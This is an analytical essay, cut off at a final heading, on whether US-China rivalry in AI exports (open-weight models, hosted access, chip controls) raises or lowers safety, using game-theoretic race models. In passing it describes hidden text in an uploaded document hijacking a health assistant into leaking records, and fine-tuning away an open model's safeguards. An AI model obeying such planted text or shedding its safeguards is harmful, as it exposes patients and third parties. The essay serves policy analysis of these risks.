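# Does US-China Competition in AI Exports Raise or Lower Safety?

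## What the two countries export and what safety means here

The United States and China are the main suppliers of artificial intelligence to the rest of the world, and both governments now promote its sale abroad as national policy. AI exports are the chips, computing services, models and applications that suppliers in one country provide to customers in another. Researchers disagree about whether the rivalry makes these products, and the world, safer or more dangerous.

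A single purchase can illustrate the disagreement over whether this competition makes AI safer. Suppose a health ministry in a middle-income country wants an assistant to answer patients' questions and help clerks with records. It can run a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, on its own servers for little more than the cost of the machines. Or it can pay a US company for online access to a more capable model that stays on the company's computers. The ministry will probably look at price and quality first. It may also want to know which model makes fewer mistakes with patients, and whether a foreign government could read the records or cut off the service. It has much less reason to care whether someone elsewhere could misuse the same model. Both suppliers have a commercial reason to be safe if the ministry chooses based on mistakes, privacy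 and continuity of service, but if price and delivery date decide the sale, spending on safety puts a supplier at a disadvantage.

### The layers of AI exports

The American and Chinese offers differ in what the seller can still do after the sale, at every stage of the supply chain.

| Layer | What the customer gets | What the seller can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors and servers in the customer's own data centre | Updates, repairs and legal conditions on use |
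| Computing | Rented time on chips in someone else's data centre | Who may rent, how much, and for how long |
| Open-weight models | A file that holds the trained parameters | Almost nothing beyond the licence terms |
| Online access | Answers from a model on the developer's machines | Filters, monitoring, changes to the model, suspension of accounts |
| Applications | A finished product, such as a records assistant | Much if the seller hosts it, little if the customer does |

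The difference between open weights and online access matters most for safety. Developers use safeguards (training, filters, monitoring and access limits) to stop a model from doing or enabling harm. With online access, the developer controls all of these and can tighten them after an incident. When a customer downloads open weights, the only safeguard included is the model's safety training, which a customer with modest skill can remove with more training. The developer cannot recall copies. Buyers may find this attractive. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, points out in CNA's *US-China AI race* that no foreign country or company can simply switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

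Customers also combine layers from both countries. Chan says that countries already run Chinese open models on servers with Nvidia chips, and that many want to keep mixing the two countries' products. The ministry in the example might well do the same, so a sale of American hardware can help spread a Chinese model.

### The American export drive

The American programme began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to spread American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. It instructed the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package must include hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security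 measures, and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. Selected packages get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

The order requires measures for the security and cybersecurity of models but does not contain the word "safety". The AI Action Plan that the administration published alongside it refers to deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The order also directs the State Department to analyse foreign regulations that may hold back American products. These could presumably include safety rules.

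By July 2026 Commerce had 78 applications from companies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told Congress that this was perhaps three times what officials had expected. "This is a race America has to win," he said, as quoted in IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*.

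On November 16, 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the programme, by then called the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI, whatever its capability. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a menu, and chosen packages will get faster export-control reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The software company Salesforce is offering AI agents that use its own and other firms' models and run on its own cloud architecture. A place on the list gives a company government help in finding a contract but, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* makes clear, is not itself a contract. Since November 30 companies have also been able to apply for help with a single foreign deal without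 assembling a full stack.

The United States pairs its sales programme with diplomacy. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to semiconductors. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. According to CNA, AI SPARK followed in July 2026 as part of Pax Silica, with money and technical support for Southeast Asian governments that want to use American AI in public services. The ministry in the example could be one of its intended customers.

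### The Chinese export drive

China's most visible AI export is the cheap or free open-weight model. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) have all released such models. Chan attributes their appeal in developing countries to their cost and to the control they give users over their data and the availability of the service. But Alibaba sells its large Qwen 4 model only as online access, and both Alibaba and Huawei rent out cloud computing abroad. Beijing has drafted controls on AI exports.

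Both countries also train people. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos who learn industrial automation and the Chinese perspective on AI at a vocational institute in Suzhou. It also describes a US-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso that teaches digital skills on American technology. People who learn on one country's tools may well buy them later, although neither example shows that they do.

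In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing presents as a way to cooperate on AI development and governance and to help developing countries build their own capabilities. Its founding members come largely from the Global South, and its members include Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Singapore, which already belongs to Pax Silica, has been invited to join. In September 2026 it was still unclear what members of either body must do. Chan said both governments had set out high-level goals but had not yet specified members' obligations, so membership is weak evidence of what a country will buy and even weaker evidence of any safety commitment.

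### What Washington withholds

The US government promotes some AI exports and blocks or requires licences for others. Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and to companies headquartered there, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. The restrictions apply to these companies wherever their data centres are, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated May 31.

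The United States has loosened its chip controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China two older chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began judging applications case by case. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, lists a 25% tariff and a cap on volume among the terms. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These terms cover how powerful the chips are and who uses them, but not the safety of the models the buyer trains.

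The controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but apparently not from renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to China. BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

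BIS released a rule to close the gap on Monday, November 16, 2026, the day Commerce named its 33 export consortia. The rule took effect on November 19 and requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting capacity among linked sites. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

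Some further provisions matter for what follows:

- Chips already in place can come under the rule. If a foreign data centre starts to serve a covered Chinese company at that scale, it needs permission, even though the sale is long over, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- Most advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities.
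- The rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repeal also removes a control on the export of model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

So the United States has extended its reach over chips after they are sold and, at least on paper, given up a control over models. Singapore is both a partner in Pax Silica and a destination that BIS regards as a diversion risk. Other buyers are getting more access. In late November, Commerce announced an agreement to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

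The severity of the rule's effects is not yet known. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, and that BIS will decide case by case. Zhipu's next flagship model was already behind schedule in November. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing.

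### How far apart the models are

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 run from about three months to nine, but they do not measure the same thing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* brings several together:

| Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (Mozilla, September 2026) | Open-weight models, whatever their country, with the frontier |
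| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | Two particular models: Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 65 points against 47 (Artificial Analysis) | The top US and Chinese models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index of many benchmarks |
| Up to 9 months | A projection, if limits on computing and distillation slow Chinese developers |

The frontier is the highest level of general capability at a given time, and distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, more capable one. The Mozilla figure is the easiest to misread because American companies also release open-weight models, though it is often a fair stand-in for China's position because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. The index scores cannot be converted into months, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly. The nine-month figure is a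 forecast published with little explanation of how it was reached. A gap of about six months is a reasonable summary for the autumn of 2026, and Chan expects it to widen in the near term.

None of these measures safety, although the Artificial Analysis index now includes a test of how often a model makes things up. The size of the gap still matters for safety in two ways. A supplier with less capable models has to compete on something else, so far mostly price and openness. And if open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, an ability now available only behind a developer's filters may be freely downloadable in about six months.

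### Three kinds of safety

"Safe" has at least three meanings in arguments about AI exports, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

Product safety is freedom from failures that hurt the buyer or user, such as errors, leaks and hijacked agents. The ministry's assistant is unsafe in this sense if it tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, or if text hidden in an uploaded document makes it send medical records to a stranger.

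Supplier trust is confidence that the seller, or its government, will not spy on, censor, manipulate or cut off the buyer. Suppose the ministry chooses the American service and its staff come to depend on it. If Washington then orders the company to suspend accounts in that country during a dispute, the ministry loses the service even if the assistant never gave a wrong answer.

Public safety means protecting people who are not party to the sale from misuse of a model or from a model acting beyond human control. Someone unconnected to the ministry might download the same open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to break into a hospital network abroad. The victims would have had no say in the purchase, and the ministry would not pay for the damage.

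A single sale can be good for one kind of safety and bad for another. With the downloaded Chinese model, the ministry keeps its records on its own machines and nobody can cut off its access. This is good for supplier trust, though the developer's training may still have slanted the model's answers on political subjects. It is bad for public safety, because no one can watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The developer of the American service can spot and block a dangerous user if it makes the effort, but the ministry must trust a foreign company with its data and a foreign government with its access. Neither way of selling ensures product safety, since either model might give the wrong dose, and the ministry would have to test both to find out.

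### Two kinds of race

Whether rivalry raises or lowers safety depends on what each competitor gains by changing its own safety level. Economists call the choice that benefits a competitor most, given what its rival has chosen, its "best reply". In a race to the top, each side's best reply is to be somewhat safer than its rival, so each improvement prompts another and both become safer. Safety falls on both sides in a race to the bottom, where the best reply is to spend somewhat less on safety than the rival.

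In this example with invented numbers, the same two sellers can end up in either race. Two companies compete for a contract worth 100. Each level of safety costs 10 and delays delivery by a month. Both start at level 2 and have an even chance of winning, so each has an expected profit of 50 − 20 = 30.

If the buyer picks the safer product, a company that moves up to level 3 wins the contract and earns 100 − 30 = 70. Its rival's best reply is to move to level 4, which would earn it 60. The companies keep raising safety until reaching the next level would cost more than the contract pays.

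If the buyer instead picks whichever product arrives first, a company that drops to safety level 1 wins and earns 100 − 10 = 90. The rival then does best by dropping to level 0, which earns 100. Only a minimum standard, a safety requirement that every seller in the market must meet, stops this decline.

The two versions have the same costs and differ only in the buyer's rule. A buyer can reward safety only if it can tell which product is safer. A government can also change how companies respond, for instance by paying for tests or pressing its own companies to ship sooner.

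A third possibility is that a seller's best choice of safety level hardly depends on its rival's. A company might keep to the level that its home regulator demands, or that it needs to avoid a disaster of its own, whatever the other country's companies do. Safety could then rise or fall in both countries without a race to the top or bottom, so a shared trend in American and Chinese models would not be enough to show that the export contest caused it. The contest could also raise product safety while lowering public safety, because buyers themselves suffer from a wrong dose or a lost service, while strangers bear the harm from misuse.

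## The case that export rivalry raises safety

People who expect the rivalry to make AI safer give two main reasons. Customers may prefer safer suppliers, so a company would have to offer a safe product to win a sale to, for example, a health ministry. Governments may also insist on safety because a rival's AI, or their own, could do them serious harm. Either argument could hold if the other failed, and they concern different kinds of safety.

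### The commercial argument

The commercial argument needs four premises:

1. Buyers value safety enough to give something up for it, such as a lower price or an earlier delivery.
2. Buyers can tell, before they sign, which supplier offers more of it.
3. Buyers can switch to another supplier, or credibly threaten to.
4. Suppliers respond to lost sales by making their products safer.

All four conditions have to hold. If the ministry worries about wrong doses but cannot compare the two assistants' error rates, it will probably choose on price. If it discovers the errors two years later, when its staff depend on the product, the supplier may face little risk of losing its business. A supplier that does lose the sale might cut its price rather than improve the product.

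Rivalry matters most for the third premise. If only American companies sold capable models, the ministry would have to take what they offered or go without. A Chinese model of similar quality gives it an alternative, perhaps one it can run on the machines it already has.

Claudia Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, defended the first premise by comparing AI to air travel and food. Wilson, then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, was answering American executives and lawmakers who said that mandatory safety tests would help China win. "If organizations can't trust AI, they won't use it," she wrote. People buy plane tickets and groceries because they expect flights and food to be safe, which Wilson attributed to safety testing. She argued that airlines and food companies would probably sell less if they stopped testing. She also pointed out that only 39% of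 Americans would trust AI at work and only 5% of US businesses were using it. Business use has grown a good deal since 2024, so distrust was at most a partial barrier.

Wilson also argues that safety is cheap, which bears on the fourth premise. She estimates that high-quality testing before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million that Google's Gemini model reportedly cost to train. Even if her estimate is several times too low, a large developer could easily afford the tests. But the estimate covers only the testing. A developer that finds a serious fault must also repair it, and may have to postpone the release while competitors go ahead.

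The comparison with planes and food is weaker for the second premise. Passengers rely on regulators who can ground unsafe planes, rather than inspecting planes themselves, and Wilson wants Congress to make AI tests compulsory. The tests she describes also mainly cover dangers to the public, such as a model helping someone build a bomb. She suggests leaving mistakes in medical diagnosis to a later stage. A model could therefore pass every test on her list and still give the ministry's patients the wrong dose.

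Law can also make the fourth premise true. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks gives the example of American credit cards. In the early 1970s, issuers made customers pay for fraud even on stolen cards. After Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, people trusted the cards more, and the payment networks, which now bore the losses, built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. The newsletter concludes from failed AI releases that commercial incentives alone do not seem to be enough.

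Both governments already appeal to buyers' worries, though mostly those about the supplier. In their export programmes, Washington stresses security and independence from its adversaries, while Beijing stresses helping developing countries that want their own AI capabilities. If these appeals win customers, each country has a reason to become a more trustworthy supplier.

### Companies that copy each other's safeguards

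Among AI companies, "race to the top" usually means rivals copying one another's safety practices. The phrase is associated with Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. Much of the pressure that the commercial argument attributes to customers comes here from a rival's example. Once one developer shows that a safeguard is practical, the others find it harder to explain why they lack it.

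In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic hoped that if safety research made models more valuable to customers, other developers would invest in it too. But it also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which corporations or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It planned to make public commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

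The main commitment became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tests each model for dangerous abilities and must add protections as it reaches set levels. At the third level, for instance, a model could let an unskilled person do work towards a biological weapon that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. Anthropic must then train and filter the model so that it refuses such requests, and must protect it from theft.

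In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months of the policy's publication. He added that Anthropic sometimes copies them. He also said that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that the delay had probably hurt it commercially.

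OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large developers under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents without Anthropic's example. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic has solved alignment*, denies that competitors adopted similar commitments. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as similar, since a company can copy a framework's levels and tests without promising to stop if it fails them.

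Anthropic has since weakened that promise. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," Amodei told Fortune (2025, later updated), adding that Anthropic's safety work made the pressure harder to bear. On the other hand, a Fortune profile of the company has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", and Anthropic has done well with business customers, though they may have chosen it for other reasons, such as how well its models write code.

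The record supports only the claim that companies copy safety practices that require little sacrifice. All of this evidence comes from American-owned companies, so it doesn't show whether Chinese developers copy American safeguards or the reverse. Companies can copy one another in months, so the answer matters more as governments fall behind. Amodei has written that AI is advancing at a lightning pace while legislation moves very slowly.

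### The California effect

Safety can also spread through trade when only one market insists on it. The political scientist David Vogel described how in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He named the process the "California effect" after the state that has led the United States on car emission standards since the early 1970s. It has four steps:

1. A large, rich market sets a strict standard for a product and keeps out products that fail it.
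2. Foreign manufacturers that want to sell there redesign their product to comply.
3. They would rather make one version than two, so they have a reason to sell the cleaner or safer version at home as well.
4. They lobby their own government to adopt the strict rule, which would also burden local competitors that have never had to meet it.

German carmakers went through these steps in the 1980s. They were major exporters to the United States, where emission rules were stricter than in Europe, and already built cars that could comply. When public alarm about acid rain led the German government to press for tighter European rules, the carmakers' position made this much easier. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains that the new rules gave German firms an advantage over some European competitors, at least for a while. The paper also finds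 that, in a large sample of developing countries, those that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. This correlation cannot prove that exports were the cause, but it is what Vogel's theory predicts.

The third step can work even without a rule. In 2009 Japan began to subsidise buyers of fuel-efficient cars. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) compared the models that Japanese companies sold in both Japan and the United States with those they sold in the United States but not in Japan. The subsidy made the American versions of the shared models 8.65% more fuel-efficient, about a third of the 25.2% improvement in Japan, even though American buyers did not receive it. The manufacturers had already paid to redesign the cars for Japan, which made it cheaper to improve the American versions.

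Some AI safeguards could spread in the same way. A developer that trains a model to make fewer medical errors for one demanding customer will probably sell the same model to everyone. Filters that run alongside the model are different, because the developer can switch them on in one country and leave them off in another.

*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) draws on later research to identify four conditions for the California effect. Cars met all four in the German case.

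| Condition | Cars | The equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the product itself | An inspector can measure what comes out of the exhaust | A limit on a model's errors, rather than a rule about how its developer runs its laboratory |
| The strict market is large compared with the exporter's home market | The United States was a huge market for cars | A major importer, or several smaller ones with similar rules |
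| Access to the market is worth more than the cost of the change | Export sales could pay for cleaner engines | Sales that outweigh the cost of extra safeguards and delay |
| The exporter's main foreign market is much stricter than its own | American emission rules were tighter than Europe's | Foreign customers that demand more than Washington or Beijing does |

The third condition explains why the United States did not change its rules when Europe banned beef from cattle treated with hormones. The United States lost an important market, but changing the rules would have cost American producers too much.

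The first condition may be the hardest for AI to meet. Steel from a dirty furnace is the same as steel from a clean one, so a foreign buyer has little reason to care about the furnace, and trade rules may prevent the buyer's government from banning the steel. Two models may likewise give the ministry identical answers even if only one developer guards its model against theft. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at best a minor influence on other US states' overall spending on pollution control. Much of that spending goes on factories, so the result fits the theory's limits.

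Vogel's theory requires that the United States and China both want to sell to the same strict customer, but not that they compete with each other. The European Union, with its AI Act, is the obvious candidate. Competition probably helps, though, because a supplier that refuses to comply loses the market to the other country.

### The security argument

The second argument would hold even if no customer cared about safety. Each government fears attacks, theft and a serious accident, so it has a selfish interest in testing AI models and restricting access to them.

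A government has to worry about attacks made with its own country's models as well as its rival's. Wilson points out that by 2024, Iranian and Chinese actors had tried to use ChatGPT in cyberattacks on American infrastructure and companies. The US government therefore has a reason to want OpenAI to check its users and block dangerous requests. The Chinese government has a similar problem with open-weight models, since attackers of Chinese networks can download them. Wilson concludes that "there is no tradeoff" between safety and American primacy. She argues that testing models before public release need not weaken a country's armed forces, because the military can get a model earlier under a private contract.

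If the American government were motivated only by fear of Chinese models, it would test them, warn against them and perhaps ban them. This could protect Americans without making any American export safer.

The country that is ahead worries about theft because a stolen model is as hard to control as an open-weight one. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American developers, and that this worried him. The closer a competitor is in capability, the more it could do with a stolen model. Better protection against theft improves public safety by keeping the most capable models behind their developers' filters, but it doesn't help the ministry's patients.

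An AI accident could hurt both exporters, whichever of them caused it. Daniel Castro, a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes this argument in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), published in the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*. Writing in a personal capacity, he says that "neither country benefits if accidents undermine confidence in the technology itself." He distinguishes failures that stay within a country, such as a self-driving car crash in Shenzhen, from those that cross borders, such as a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks. After a disaster of the second kind, he expects a global backlash, pressure for sweeping restrictions and perhaps duplicate tests across importing countries.

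Nuclear power offers a precedent. Japan had failed to enforce its safety rules properly before the 2011 tsunami struck the Fukushima power plant. Navigating AI Risks describes the public backlash as a devastating blow to the country's whole nuclear industry. The backlash hurt even operators with better safety records than the one responsible.

An example with invented numbers shows when this motive is enough to make a country pay for safety. Suppose each country expects to earn 100 from AI exports, and a serious accident with either country's models would lead importers to ban models from both. A safety programme in one country that lowers the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points would save each country an expected 10. Out of self-interest, a country would pay for the programme if it cost 6, but neither would pay for it alone if it cost 15, even though together they would save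 20.

This may be why Castro does not rely on competition to make AI safe. He expects it to drive capabilities, and he wants the two governments to cooperate on the risks they share. They could report incidents to each other, jointly attack advanced models in controlled tests, and study how to stop people from removing safeguards. American and Soviet scientists worked together on the security of nuclear material during the Cold War, and Castro thinks this kind of work requires technical competence but no political trust.

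The two arguments are stronger together. Customers have reasons to demand product safety and supplier trust, and governments have reasons to protect the public from misuse and loss of control. If both arguments were right, the rivalry would raise all three kinds of safety.

### What each premise predicts

Each claim has consequences that people can check against what buyers, companies and governments do.

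| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers value safety | They pay more or wait longer for a safer model | Price, speed and capability explain nearly all their choices |
| Buyers can tell who offers it | Test results available before the sale predict later failures, and buyers use them | Faults come to light only after purchase, or tests disagree about which model is safer |
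| Buyers can switch | Customers leave a supplier after a serious failure | They stay because moving would cost too much |
| Suppliers respond | A company improves its safeguards after losing sales over safety | It cuts prices or releases sooner instead |
| Companies copy safeguards | Rivals adopt a safeguard soon after the first company does, and keep it when it becomes costly | They had similar plans already, or drop the safeguard under pressure |
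| Strict markets spread their rules | Exporters sell the compliant model elsewhere and support the same rule at home | They make a separate version for the strict market, or leave it |
| Governments fear attacks and theft | They test and restrict their own country's models more as the dangers grow | They restrict only foreign models, or loosen the rules to help their exporters |
| Governments fear a shared backlash | Importers turn against both countries' suppliers after an accident, and the two governments share warnings | Importers punish only the supplier at fault, and its rival takes the customers |

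## The case that export rivalry lowers safety

When buyers choose on price, capability and delivery date, each supplier has a reason to cut its safety work, even if both would be better off if neither did.

Suppose again that two companies compete for a contract worth 100 and the buyer takes whichever product arrives first. This time each company can test its product fully or skip the tests and deliver early. An untested product may cause an accident that turns customers against both companies, at an expected cost of 30 to each. If both test, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one skips the tests, it wins the contract and expects 100 − 30 = 70, while the company that tested expects −30 because it loses the contract and still bears the expected cost of an accident. If both skip the tests, each expects 50 − 30 = 20. Each company expects to earn more by skipping the tests,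 whatever its rival does, so both skip them and expect 20 instead of 50.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race between countries as one. In its model, each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability, so both cut safety to the lowest workable level. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because neither country gains anything from safety itself. In other models, the competitors fear a disaster as well as defeat, which makes it possible to work out how far safety falls.

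### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. They had no export market in mind, but they suggest that the model also fits other races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
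- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The variable e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is high, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

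Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. How safe can the leader be without losing its lead?

1. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level.
2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so it expects s(1 − e).
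4. Undercutting therefore pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as saying that s is greater than Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The paper gives this formula with only a brief explanation.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4 at the same lead, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader's safety (0.5 − 0.2) or not (0.5 × 0.6). Enmity of 0.2 or less would allow complete safety. But if the teams were exactly level, the winner would take no precautions, however mild their enmity.

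In this version the second team never actually wins by cutting corners. The leader gives up safety because the second team could.

### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses s = µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(en − e + 1). In both cases safety cannot exceed 1. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

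| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous in every column, and so does going from two teams to five. But more teams can make the race safer in the middle column if µ is high enough, because only weak teams skimp on safety there, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

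The authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know where they stand relative to their rivals. Without that information, a team settles on a compromise between safety and speed, but knowing that a rival is close gives it a strong reason to cut safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the same question for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. States that learn their rivals' capabilities may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow gap and cut safety drastically. On balance, open information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

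The last column is probably closest to the American and Chinese case, since outsiders can run benchmarks on both countries' models. It is harder to say whether there are two teams or more, because each government backs its own side, but several companies in each country also compete with one another.

### Adding customers

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no customers, so safety always counts against a team. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from the paper.

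Suppose a share b of the cost of safety comes back as sales, which the team can spend on capability. The net cost of safety is then (1 − b)s, and a team's score is c − (1 − b)s. The second team gains less from each cut, so to win it must go below the leader's safety by Δ/(1 − b) instead of Δ. The same steps as before give

s = Δ/((1 − b)e), at most 1.

For a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is:

| Share of the cost that returns as sales | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
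|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| b = 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

As b approaches 1, even a tiny lead is enough for maximum safety. At exactly 1, safety no longer affects who wins, so the formula would divide by zero. Above 1, safety earns back more than it costs, so a team that cuts it lowers its own score, and both teams choose the maximum.

b is probably high for product safety, such as giving the right doses, and close to 0 for filters that only protect third parties from misuse. Competition could therefore push a company to improve product safety while weakening misuse filters in the same model.

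### The safety that competition leaves out

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on race models, reaches a similar conclusion by defining safety more narrowly. Competing developers will provide any safety that helps a product win, and he counts that as part of performance. Only the remaining safety is at stake in a race. If a developer reduced wrong doses, that would not count against his view, because buyers pay for accuracy.

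This definition answers much of the commercial argument, but it also makes the claim partly true by construction, because competition is bound to neglect the safety it does not reward. Evidence is still needed on how much safety goes unrewarded and how fast that safety shrinks as competitive pressure grows.

Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the slope of a competitor's chance of winning as it invests more in winning, if its rival's investment stays the same. The slope is flat when effort makes no difference, as in a lottery or when one side is very far ahead. It can be steep when the two are level. Suppose a month of testing is worth 10 to a company because it prevents accidents, and the contract is worth 100. If skipping the month raises the company's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, it gains 2 and loses 10, so it tests. If skipping raises the chance by 20 points, the company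 skips the tests. As the pressure rises, some competitors drop out, and the rest invest more in winning and less in everything else.

According to Dafoe, a race can lower safety even when the only person at risk is the one taking the risk, and harm to outsiders makes the problem worse. He compares the race to an auction in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

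*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a race of this kind, in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

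The researchers had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

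These results suggest that people respond more to a rival's recklessness than to the size of the danger, but the results need to be replicated. Every pair also competed under the same rules, and no group worked without competition, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour the race caused.

### Whether a closer race is more dangerous

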